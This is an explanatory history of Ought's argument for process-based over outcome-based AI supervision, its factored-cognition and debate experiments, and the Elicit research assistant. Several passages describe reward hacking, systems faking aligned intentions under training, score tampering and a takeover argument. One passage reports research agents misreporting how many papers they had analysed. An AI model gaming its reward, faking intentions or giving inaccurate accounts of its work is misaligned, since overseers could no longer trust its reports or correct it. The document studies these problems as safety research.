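# Ought's attempt to make process-based AI commercially competitive

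## Ought, Elicit and the two ways of supervising an AI system

Ought was a non-profit research laboratory that Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist, started in 2017 to work out how machine learning could help people reason. Jungwon Byun, previously head of growth at the online lender Upstart, joined him in 2019. Their best-known work is Elicit, a research assistant that people use to find academic papers, ask questions about them and summarise the findings, according to Ought's *Elicit* page. In 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose (Ought, 2023).

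Ought built Elicit both to help researchers and to demonstrate what it considered a safer way to build AI. It thought that the usual way of training AI, on final results, would become dangerous as systems grew more capable, and that developers could instead build AI from small, understandable steps and supervise each one directly. In an August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought said it wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof", a working example that other developers would copy because doing so made commercial sense, whatever they thought about safety. Ought's tests of success, set out that April, covered both purposes. Elicit should increase the amount of good reasoning in the world and teach people something about how to design safe AI.

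Ought was a non-profit partly because of timing. In a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Stuhlmüller recalled that he had tried the idea of a startup and found it too early, while a university post would have made it hard to hire good engineers. So he set up a laboratory to do research until the technology caught up. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records an early grant of $525,000 from that funder and mentions another from Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano and Owain Evans of Oxford both sat on the board, and Christiano's ideas shaped the research programme more than those of anyone else outside the staff.

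### How a model gets its behaviour

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a developer runs it on examples, measures how far its output is from a target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained this way on a vast amount of text to predict the next piece of text, so nobody writes the rules it ends up following.

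According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in ability have come increasingly from what developers do after that first stage. WebGPT, an OpenAI system from December 2021 that answers questions by searching the web, is a useful example because its developers used most of the standard methods on it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) started with the language model GPT-3, which could not operate their text-only browser. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions, then trained GPT-3 further to produce the commands those people gave, such as searching, clicking a link or quoting a passage. Continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples is called fine-tuning. When the examples are human actions, as here, the model learns by imitation.

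Imitation does not directly reward good answers, so the team also gathered about 21,500 comparisons in which a person picked the better of two answers to the same question. They used most of these to train a second network, a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point means roughly a 73% chance, and a lead of two points roughly 88%.

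Reinforcement learning uses a number like this as a reward. The model browses, writes its answer and receives a score at the end. Training then adjusts the weights so that the actions that came before a high score become more likely, without anyone having to judge which searches were sensible. End-to-end training is the broader term for adjusting every part of a system jointly from one overall feedback signal.

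### The spectrum from process to outcome

In April 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* placed AI systems on a spectrum. Outcome-based systems are at one end, and their parts all change together to improve a score on the final result. Process-based systems are at the other end. They are built from steps that a person can understand, and each step is judged on how well it does its own job. The post compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers could not launch a few hundred telescopes and keep the design that worked, so they trusted it because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them.

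Developers can supervise a question-answering system by its process or by its outcomes. In the outcome-based version, a developer trains one network to turn questions into answers. The network may look up documents along the way, but training also adjusts how it does this to improve the final answer.

The process-based version uses a separate network for each step. One turns the question into web search queries, another picks relevant extracts from the search results, and a third condenses a long answer into a short one. People train each network separately, using demonstrations or feedback for its task. If the final answer is wrong, someone can read the queries, then the extracts, to find the step that went wrong.

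The intermediate version keeps the separate steps but stops imitating human queries. Instead, the search step learns whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers. No researcher might think of typing these queries, and nobody has to know why they work.

Ought gave WebGPT as the example of this last version. That places WebGPT correctly on the line between the two kinds of supervision, but the reason is imprecise. WebGPT did start by imitating human queries, but its best version used no reinforcement learning. Instead, the imitating model produced 64 answers to a question, and a reward model chose the one with the highest score. The outcome signal was used to select among finished answers and did not change the weights of the model that ran the searches. People preferred this version's answers to those of the imitating model alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a version that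 used reinforcement learning without this selection.

The same experiment also suggests why developers find outcome signals tempting. People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that the preference data was essential, since a system trained only to imitate people should not be expected to outperform them, although they allowed that it might by making fewer random errors. Anyone building from human-endorsed steps would need another way to exceed human performance.

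### Alignment and the trouble with scores

Ought used "alignment" to refer to what a system is "trying to do". In a 2018 talk published by Ought, Stuhlmüller described an aligned system as one whose cognitive work all goes towards the tasks people intend it to help with. Someone who supervises only the inputs and outputs cannot observe where that work goes. He was already describing the same spectrum, under the names external and internal supervision, and expected practical systems to mix the two.

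The first difficulty is finding a training signal, as Christiano and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a picture or judge an answer. But some tasks, such as designing a transit system, are too complicated for a person to perform or judge, so a developer is likely to use something easier to measure instead. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei warned in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that such a substitute can lead to poor performance or misaligned behaviour.

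This might happen with a literature review. Suppose raters read only the finished text and give high marks to reviews that look thorough. A system can earn those marks by working through 200 papers or by writing prose that merely gives that impression. If the raters cannot tell the difference, training will reinforce either approach, because it strengthens whatever behaviour led to the high mark. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to check is called reward hacking. WebGPT's developers guarded against a mild form of it during reinforcement learning. They penalised the model for drifting too far from the imitating version, so that it would not over-exploit the quirks of the reward model.

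Ought argued that a sufficiently capable system would eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if doing so became an easier way to raise its score. It based this forecast on first principles, and said in 2022 that AI systems were not yet good at gaming the measures people set for them.

Judging each step separately still requires somebody to score it, but the rater has to take less on trust. Ought's example was the question "Was this a double-blind study?", which a system could break down until one model only had to determine whether, according to a given paragraph, there was a placebo. The model might return a confidence level and highlight the phrases it relied on, and a person could check the answer in a few seconds. It is harder to tell whether a thousand such answers add up to a sound judgement about a body of research.

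The idea of building up from small questions came from Christiano, who called it amplification. A person who cannot plan the defence of a whole computer network can still split the job into defending against attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and attacks that exploit how the two interact, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. AI systems first learn to do those pieces. People then use the systems to help with slightly larger tasks, and the solutions become training material for the next round. Ought studied whether hard thinking can be done through many small, separate pieces of work, and named this research programme factored cognition.

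### Training a model and combining models

Ought did not clearly separate training an AI system on subtasks from running an existing model on them, a distinction that matters for everything that came later. Writing on a forum as stuhlmueller, Ought's founder said that there were roughly two ways of training AI systems, end-to-end training and decomposition into subtasks that people can understand, and that Elicit was the bet on the second. His subtasks were thinking up subquestions, finding the most relevant papers, answering a question from a paper's abstract, and summarising the answers. But a developer could do all four without training anything, by calling an existing language model four times with different instructions.

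Ought and Elicit did some training of models and some combining of them. Training changes a model's weights. In combining, ordinary software gives a model a piece of work and passes the output to the next model, or back to the same one, without changing any weights. Programmers call this software scaffolding. In a 2024 interview, Stuhlmüller used that word for Elicit's approach, which he contrasted with training a foundation model (a large general-purpose one). Byun spoke in the same interview of training AI systems to perform each step robustly.

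A system can look process-based because it is divided into components with distinct roles, yet still be trained on outcomes. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has three networks: one represents the state of the game, one predicts how an action changes that state, and one estimates the value of a position and suggests moves. All three were trained together to win and to be consistent with each other, so the network that predicts the effects of actions need not model the game in a way that a person could follow. Ought used MuZero as a warning that a component's label is a poor guide to what the component does.

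The reverse is also possible, and it is how Elicit works now. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller said that all the models are outcome-trained. He said Elicit deals with this by having a model write a short program in a special-purpose language, along the lines of "screen all these papers, then extract data from all of them", which software then runs as written. To show why this was needed, he said his team had just told several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many they had really analysed, he reported replies to the effect that it had not been 100. A program that calls a model once for each paper prevents that failure, but it cannot show what happens inside the model during any one call.

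Ought acknowledged that no amount of decomposition makes a system entirely process-based. Training adjusts the numbers in each layer of a neural network to improve the performance of the whole network, so every network is outcome-based to some degree, including the small ones inside a process-based system. One reader of the 2022 post asked whether fine-tuned models had the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems. Another person, in the August session, worried that the models inside the steps would be misaligned. Ought answered that a model with little computing power and memory has less room for hidden knowledge. That answer is reasonable for small models but gets weaker as the models get larger, and a company that wants to stay competitive will be under pressure to use large ones.

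Money also kept the two activities apart. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It cost less in Ought's early years, but Ought was also smaller then. The grants that Open Philanthropy lists for 2018, 2019 and 2020 total about $3.1 million. A laboratory of that size could fine-tune modest models and arrange other people's models into a careful workflow, but it had no say in how the largest models were trained. The companies that Elicit was supposed to persuade made those decisions.

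## Experiments with people and the turn to a product, 2017 to 2021

The language models of the late 2010s could not reason through open-ended questions, so Ought used people in their place. It wanted to know whether people who each briefly see only a small piece of a problem can together solve what one person can solve seeing all of it. Stuhlmüller raised this question with several AI safety groups in the spring of 2018, in Ought's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018).

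If people could do this, models could later take over the pieces. Otherwise, a system built from small pieces would be less capable than one trained as a whole, and developers would have to give up performance for safety.

When an ordinary team divides up work, its members know what they are working on and can spend weeks learning about it. Ought wanted pieces that made sense on their own, so that someone could do one part of a physics problem without having seen the whole problem or even knowing that it concerned physics.

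### Question trees and programming relays

Ought's main tool was Mosaic, a web application for building trees of questions. A participant opened a workspace containing one question and could either answer it or write subquestions for other people. Those people did the same in their own workspaces, and their answers went back up the tree. By July 2018, Ought had tried this only informally, with single users, and thought it should already have run simple group experiments (Ought, 2018).

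Ought (2018) held seven hour-long group sessions at the end of that year, with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit) and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and they generally had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

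Ought was reluctant to conclude much. It called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", expected participants to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, and suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard part of the problem. Taking roughly twelve times as long is still a serious drawback on a task that a teenager can do alone, although the participants were beginners using unfinished software.

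Ben Goldhaber ran a parallel series called Relay, which had no tree. Each volunteer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming problems, then left their notes and code to the next person. By Ought's count, 98 people took 281 turns on 40 puzzles, worked about 47 hours in total and solved four of the puzzles. The longest chain had 41 people, and a one-line bug remained at the end, probably because ten minutes was too little time to find it.

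The result of four out of 40 makes the relays look worse than they were. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and the relays gave each puzzle about 70 minutes on average, spread over seven turns. Many chains must have stopped before using as much time as a solo programmer needs. Relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, which requires handing over a small question that stands alone. Each Relay player instead inherited a shared document and had to work out what mattered in it.

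### From doing the work to checking it

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people break down the work of answering a question to having them break down the work of judging answers that someone else had produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking is often easier than doing, as with a Sudoku, and the trees of subtasks for producing answers to interesting questions had grown extremely large. A judgement that one answer is better than another can also serve as a reward for training a model. Ought added that it would like to use AI systems trained end to end, as long as it could evaluate their outputs. In 2022, by contrast, it wanted to reduce the use of end-to-end training.

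In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, never the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it offered competing answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a different judge used the same procedure to decide which expert's reply was honest. Nobody could misquote the review.

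These trees grew too. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their tactics suited only this game. In October 2019 Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought also tested GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on breaking questions into simpler ones. A system that split compound questions and looked up the answers to the parts on Google got about 30% right. On estimation puzzles, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model's steps matched the human steps 15% of the time. Ought took both results as weak evidence that fine-tuning language models to decompose questions might be promising.

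### Judging arguments about film reviews

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested finished arguments instead of the earlier back-and-forth. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same person then built a small tree of subclaims supporting the claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Other participants judged single steps. Some saw a subclaim and its quotations, while others saw the main claim and its subclaims, which they had to assume were true.

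Each judge gave a probability that the claim they saw was true. Ought combined the judgements on a step by taking a chosen percentile of them, and counted the step as valid if the result was above a chosen threshold. It rejected the whole argument if any step was invalid. Under this rule, if judges pass a sound step nine times in ten and their errors are independent, a sound four-step argument passes only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The average full tree had 4.2 steps.

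Ought collected 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim could not guess whether it was true, and when forced to choose, they got 20 out of 51 right. For each kind of tree, Ought then picked the percentile and threshold that accepted the largest number of true claims, with more than 80% of the accepted claims being true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
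|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of a full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Moving from quotations to full trees gained one true claim and removed one false one, and Ought said it could not tell from its results whether the two differed significantly. The gain over seeing no evidence is larger, but Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which inflates the results in every row. With other settings, accuracy for the full trees fell to 59% or 55%.

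Ought concluded that judging step by step could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was "brittle" even for arguments of a few steps because judges disagreed so much. It also acknowledged flaws in the experiment. Employees who knew its aims had written both the claims and the trees, many participants had judged several steps of the same tree, and some judges of the full trees had seen more text than others.

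The individual mistakes are more informative than the accuracy figures. In one case, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a jibe at immature adults. Clues elsewhere in the review made this clear, but they were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought wrote the general pattern as P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1, meaning that the false claim S looks likely given only the quotation q but very unlikely given the full text t as well. Judges also rejected true claims for a similar reason. Of twelve such rejections under one setting, six involved evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree.

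Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with deeper trees, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. But it had ended these experiments at the end of 2019, as it mentioned when introducing its next project (Ought, 2020). A reader later asked, under Evans's forum post announcing the results, what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes of this kind.

### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

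In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted what he called an uncharitable rant about problem factorization, another name for task decomposition. He criticized an idealised version of Christiano's amplification, in which helpers with little time hand subproblems to further helpers without limit. He thought this would obviously work badly because it amounted to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies work badly, even though most of their staff mean well, because coordination is scarce. For example, he thought a lawyer and a business owner working together would usually write a worse contract than a business owner who knows the law. He added that companies have strong incentives to solve such problems but have found no general solution.

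Relay was the only one of Ought's experiments he discussed. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating one another's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Another participant remembered a more mixed experience. Reading ten pages of notes sometimes took ten minutes. But when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, the next player could do it without understanding the full puzzle.

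Wentworth accepted that some problems divide well, citing assembly lines as proof. He objected to relying on this in general, because an alignment scheme based on decomposition has to split every problem. A single subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial is enough to break it. A research assistant does not have to meet that standard. Elicit could be a good product even if only researchers' common tasks divided well and Wentworth was right about decomposition as an approach to alignment.

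Byun, writing as jungofthewon, replied for Ought that people could keep finding real-world examples for and against factorization forever. She was more interested in how the field should learn from results, and whether it could borrow practices such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data. Wentworth answered that the existing world offers far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost. Byun's point about method was reasonable, given how Ought had chosen its settings in 2020, but she did not answer his argument about companies.

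Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disputed that argument. He said identical copies of a model would have less reason for politics than office workers, who have goals of their own. A designer could also work out an elaborate protocol once and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to teach each employee. And after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the system would approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers, far larger than any human one.

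Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and said that testing them on people should then be a high priority, and he credited Ought with partly doing this. He was not persuaded by the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also thought good intentions would not be enough, since a persuasive but wrong message can travel up the tree if each honest worker finds it worth passing on.

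Shah had also predicted Relay's poor results. Before anyone played, he guessed that one puzzle would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He thought the approach promising even then, so the results gave him little reason to change his mind.

How much we can conclude from the experiments depends on which difficulties came from using people. Participants needed time to get familiar with the material, learned the conventions slowly and disagreed with one another. A model reads a page in seconds, and a developer can call the same model thousands of times with the same instructions. Its copies would probably disagree less than people do, but they may also share more errors, which combining their judgements would not remove.

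Other difficulties came from dividing the text into short extracts. Someone who sees the word "brats" without the context that settles its meaning can't tell what it refers to, and neither could a model. So the experiments are fairly good evidence about what is lost when a text is divided, but poor evidence about what a large, practised or automated system could do. They also did not test whether many small steps do better than one capable model given the whole problem, which is the comparison that would matter most to a competitor.

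### Forecasting, and the research behind it

Ought built the first version of Elicit for judgmental forecasting, which relies on human judgement where there is too little suitable data for a statistical model. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) uses the example of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn Roe v. Wade, its abortion ruling. Users could split a question into parts, attach notes and enter rough probabilities for ranges of outcomes. Elicit turned these probabilities into a full distribution and showed what else they implied. Ought also wrote Ergo, an open-source Python library for combining human judgements with statistical models.

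Forecasting suited factored cognition because distant events provide almost no feedback for reinforcement learning, and a system that only imitates forecasters will probably not do much better than they do. Ought planned for Elicit to learn the steps of its users' reasoning, first suggesting a factor or a subquestion and eventually whole decompositions. Users would then be able to check parts of a chain of reasoning that they could not evaluate as a whole. In October 2020 this was still mostly a plan, and people did most of the thinking themselves.

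Ought soon moved away from forecasting. In that October post, it had already described research as the most time-consuming part of forecasting. In its *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said it had left Ergo behind because the bottleneck for many questions was the research and reasoning behind a good forecast, and better forecasting software did little to help with that.

GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020, made it possible to automate some of that research. Sempere (2020), in *forecasting newsletter october 2020*, mentioned Stuhlmüller's attempts to use it for forecasting. Ought could already extract a question's data sources and settlement rules from long descriptions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and expected to do the same for papers soon. In mid-December, about two months after presenting Elicit as a forecasting tool, Byun was looking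 for people to test a research assistant based on GPT-3.

Ought chose literature review as the first research task and began building a tool for it around autumn 2021, mostly for empirical questions such as what effect a treatment has. It wanted researchers as its first users because they have high standards for rigour and careful reasoning, so Elicit could copy their methods. Researchers also spend much of their time judging the strength of evidence, and questions about this, such as whether a study was double-blind, are well suited to being broken into smaller parts.

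That made literature review a sensible place to start, but it was easier than the problems that had motivated Ought. Someone can check a claim about a paper against the paper, much as Ought's experts could check a claim against a film review. Answers to long-range policy questions are hard to verify, and no passage settles them. Ought intended to move from literature review to other research work and then to reasoning in general, so success with papers would leave the hardest part of its case untested.

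### Why a product and not papers

Someone in the August session asked why Ought did not work directly on alignment, which Stuhlmüller took to mean writing papers and theoretical posts. He said that Ought's approach depended on reasoning steps that people endorse, and that these are hard to study without people who care about good reasoning and want to use it on difficult problems. Elicit's users, he said, were such people. He doubted that Ought would have built a product if its research agenda had been more theoretical.

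Building a product also gave Ought a way to choose which tasks to study. In the factored cognition experiments, choosing between essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts had felt about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. It had faced a similar problem in an earlier collaboration on predicting people's slow, considered judgements from their quick ones. That project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, produced little, and left Ought worried that lessons from stand-in tasks would not apply to the setting it cared about.

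His other reasons were more general. Alignment research will eventually have to work in practice, and he thought some groups should develop theory and applications together, especially if powerful AI might arrive soon. The team liked building things and learned faster that way. Elicit could also serve as an existence proof for other developers.

Stuhlmüller gave this account well over a year after Ought changed course, and it may be simpler than the actual decision. Ought was interested in a product before the disappointing results of 2019. In December 2018, it said that it needed to be clearer about how much it was a research lab and how much it was aiming at a product.

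He also acknowledged that Ought might learn nothing new about alignment from the features users found most useful, and that the best way to solve a product problem could sometimes be just to use a larger model. Ought might also apply decomposition where it was not needed. He thought the benefits had outweighed these tensions so far, but expected Ought to find it harder to make good choices about them as a for-profit company.

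## The 2022 case for process-based systems and for proving them with a product

Ought set out its reasons for building Elicit in three forum posts in April 2022. The first, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, made the general case for process-based systems on 5 April. Ought published its plan for Elicit on 9 April. On 12 April it posted a shorter summary for the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about risks from AI.

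Ought said the first post contained almost no new ideas, and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. The argument has four premises. Process-based systems let people use AI on tasks whose outcomes nobody can measure. They are also safer, because they have no outcome score to learn to game. Both process-based and outcome-based systems are attractors, meaning that developers find them hard to leave once established, but outcome-based systems are much stronger attractors. In 2022 it was still unclear which would dominate among the most powerful systems. Ought concluded that it was crucial to push towards process-based training right away.

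### Tasks whose outcomes nobody can measure

A developer who wants to train a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts has to wait thirty years for the first results. Ought also listed policy, planning by people and institutions, and alignment research as tasks with slow feedback. Feedback comes much sooner for keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in a short conversation or designing new toxic molecules, so Ought thought it much easier for AI to surpass people at these tasks. It wanted AI to improve at the slow tasks relative to the quick ones, especially because people would need help with the slow tasks to guide the development of AI itself. It called this kind of relative improvement "differential capabilities".

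One of its examples was an AI adviser on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on trades, product launches and hires, so it favours actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who can examine them thoroughly with other AI tools. Ought also described a compromise in which an opaque predictor of long-term results chooses among actions that look about equally good in advance.

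People already accept some conclusions without seeing an outcome. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the sediment around them, and they date that sediment from iron-bearing minerals that record the polarity of the Earth's magnetic field when the layer formed. Nobody can check the answer directly, so confidence in it depends on each step of the reasoning.

For AI to work this way, either the designer or the system has to divide the long task into short steps. The system can do it because dividing up a task is itself a task. Ought claimed the benefit only if the division could be done reliably, and its experiments with people had given only weak evidence that anyone could do that.

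### The iron-supplement example

Ought worked through the case of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. An outcome-based developer might have raters score a model's answers to many such questions and train the model to earn high ratings. But a rater who reads that iron will probably reduce someone's tiredness cannot tell whether it will. Even the person who takes the pills may not find out, because they won't know how they would have felt without them. A clear and confident answer would tend to get a high rating whether or not it was right.

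Ought proposed a series of steps for the same question. The table sets them beside the things a supervisor could check.

| Step | What a supervisor could check |
|---|---|
| Clarify the question: what kind of iron, what benefits, and what would settle the decision | Whether the clarified question is the one the person cares about |
| Search for candidate papers, using the question and related terms | Whether the search terms are sensible |
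| For each study, ask whether it addresses this question or a close one, in people similar to the person asking | The study's aims and its description of the participants |
| Ask whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials | The methods section |
| Ask whether the risk of bias is acceptable and whether there are glaring criticisms | The methods and published critiques, against an agreed threshold |
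| Discard any study that fails one of these tests | Whether the discarded studies match the answers above |
| Combine the remaining studies into an answer that explains the evidence | Whether the answer follows from those studies |
| If no studies remain, loosen the question and search again | Whether the looser question is still useful |

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose at random which participants receive the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies.

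Suppose a healthy man of 60 asks the question, and the system recommends supplements based on five trials. A supervisor who checks the step that tests for similar participants finds that all five trials recruited pregnant women. The developer can then train that step on better examples without changing the others. Someone who saw only the recommendation might not notice a problem and would not know which step to fix. The supervisor can also give the system full marks for careful work even if a later trial overturns the answer.

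Checking every step still leaves gaps. It is easy to check whether the system correctly handled each paper it found, but much harder to tell which papers the search missed. Two competent reviewers could also combine the same trials into different answers. Ought itself called this process far from great.

The example is also favourable because medicine already has an agreed way to do the work, which Ought gave as a reason for starting with literature review. Systematic reviewing follows explicit methods meant to make the synthesis of research reproducible, so it provided a procedure to copy and a benchmark for measuring progress. Elicit's developers could study how experts worked and build models for the individual steps, instead of gathering thousands of questions with finished reviews and training a network to produce something similar. For a task such as predicting the effects of an AI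 law over thirty years, there is no comparable procedure, and people would first have to agree on what a good process is.

### Safety without an outcome score

The second premise follows from Ought's forecast that sufficiently capable systems would tamper with their own scores. Ought traced the problem to long-term objectives that nobody knows how to write down, such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers instead use substitutes that do not fully distinguish what seems good from what is good.

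In the August question session, Stuhlmüller linked this to an argument by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to AI taking over. He said her argument depended on end-to-end training from a feedback signal, usually human evaluations. Such a signal gives the same reward to a system with the right intentions and to one that fakes them during training. Ought wanted to undermine the assumption of end-to-end training by not training the parts of a system jointly. It proposed starting with small models already known to perform their tasks and combining them, with help from AI, into larger systems. Stuhlmüller called this "interpretability-by-construction". Researchers usually train a large network first and then try to find out what it has learned.

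Rating each step separately changes what training rewards. If people reward an extraction model only for finding the most relevant passage, its reward doesn't depend on whether the user likes the final answer, so it isn't trained to pick passages that will lead to a flattering conclusion. It could still learn to fool the person who rates the passages, but that person can compare them with the source document.

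Stuhlmüller called end-to-end training on outcomes machine learning's "magic juice" and doubted that Ought could avoid it completely, but he thought even a partial reduction would help. Each part of a system that people understood by design would leave less work for researchers trying to decipher networks from the inside or find out what models know but do not report. Ought regarded that research as complementary to its own.

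Ought also expected its two reasons for preferring process, making AI useful for reasoning and preventing AI takeover, to merge over time. In 2022 they looked like separate projects, and people asked which one Ought was working on. Ought replied that if AI makes most decisions, developers who can only build outcome-based systems will either be unable to use AI for most of the things they care about or use highly effective systems that pursue flawed objectives. This assumes that better outcome measures will not solve the problem, which one of Ought's critics disputed.

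### Two attractors of unequal strength

Ought conceded that a developer can almost always improve any one metric by training end to end. End-to-end training can choose any weights at which every component does its own job, and also weights at which the components do something else. The best score possible with end-to-end training is therefore at least as high as the best score possible when every component does its own job. Training may fail to find the best weights, and the metric may leave out much of what matters, but a developer who looks only at the metric has no reason to keep each component to its own job.

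Ought described how a system would stop being process-based. A developer starts with a sensible division of the task, tracks an overall metric, and adjusts all the components together to improve it. In a question-answering system, the extraction step might start to pass on slightly irrelevant passages that lead the summarising step to produce wording that raters like, which raises the overall score. The step is still called "extraction", but nobody can judge it separately any more. Ought expected most digital systems to face strong pressure of this kind eventually, but less of it if process-based systems performed well.

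It then suggested how an advanced process-based system might resist. One part of the system suggests actions, with reasons. Suppose it proposes changing some weights because tests show better overall results, although the change would make the system less modular. Another part checks the proposal for errors and weighs its benefits and drawbacks. It rejects the change because of a standing rule that each component must have a clear role that makes sense independently of the overall goal.

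Ought admitted that this made the process attractor look much narrower than the outcome attractor. The mechanism protects only the system that contains it, so it doesn't stop a competitor from training end to end. It also requires a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role of their own and components that don't. Without that distinction, a system could approve a series of small changes that each look harmless and end up very different from how it started.

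### An open race

In April 2022, more than two years before outcome-trained reasoning models appeared, Ought thought that process-based systems were ahead because most of the world's software used little machine learning. Where software did use a model, the model usually had a small and fairly understandable job, such as ranking results, within a much larger system. But this was a lead for conventional software, and it did not show that a collection of language models working on small steps could compete with one trained on the whole task.

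The history of machine learning gave reason to doubt that process-based systems could compete. Computer vision and language processing had both started with structured systems, which end-to-end systems then replaced. Ought said that the structured systems were now much worse and that nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. OpenAI and DeepMind also had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Ought thought that their researchers preferred outcome-based approaches even where these worked worse.

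If that last claim was right, persuasion could still work. Impressive results from process-based feedback might change researchers' tastes and the skills laboratories built up, and Ought thought future norms or transparency laws might help too. Ought expected things to go fairly well if, by the time AI transformed the world, most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome training.

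Its example of a search engine shows what a small amount could mean. One model might judge whether an author is an expert in the field, while others answer questions about whether a result is trustworthy. Developers could then use users' ratings to train a tiny network that sets the weight of each answer, so the ratings would affect how the answers are combined but not the answers themselves.

### The bet on Elicit

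Ought planned to show all this with a product, Elicit. In its 12 April summary, Ought gave two criteria for success. The first was to increase good reasoning in the world, both by pushing the frontier forward for experts and by making careful reasoning easier for people who lack the time, tools or training. The second was to teach people about safe designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work. To do that, Elicit had to be a machine learning system that scales up, built from task decompositions that people can understand and supervised by process.

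Ought called these criteria "fundamentally intertwined" because it was betting on process-based designs. They would be intertwined only if that bet succeeded. Elicit could meet the first criterion and fail the second if researchers came to love a version that ran on one large outcome-trained model. Neither criterion required other developers to copy Elicit.

James Brady, Ought's head of engineering, supplied that part in August. He said that alignment research had already identified many of the risks and bad patterns to avoid, but that the field still lacked "safety attractors", alternatives that were both safer than the current approach and competitive with it. Elicit was meant to show that such an alternative worked for certain complex tasks. Elicit later used the term "alignment windfalls" for safety work that also helps a product compete. Brady's attractors would draw in developers who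 were using other approaches, whereas the mechanism in the April post would only keep an existing system from changing.

Together, the posts and the August session imply a chain of six steps:

1. Ought builds a research assistant that people find useful.
2. The assistant is visibly process-based, so observers can credit the approach for its success.
3. It performs at least as well as outcome-based alternatives.
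4. Other developers notice.
5. They copy the approach because it benefits them.
6. They do so before the design of the most powerful systems is settled.

Even if each of the six steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have only about a 26% chance of holding (0.8⁶).

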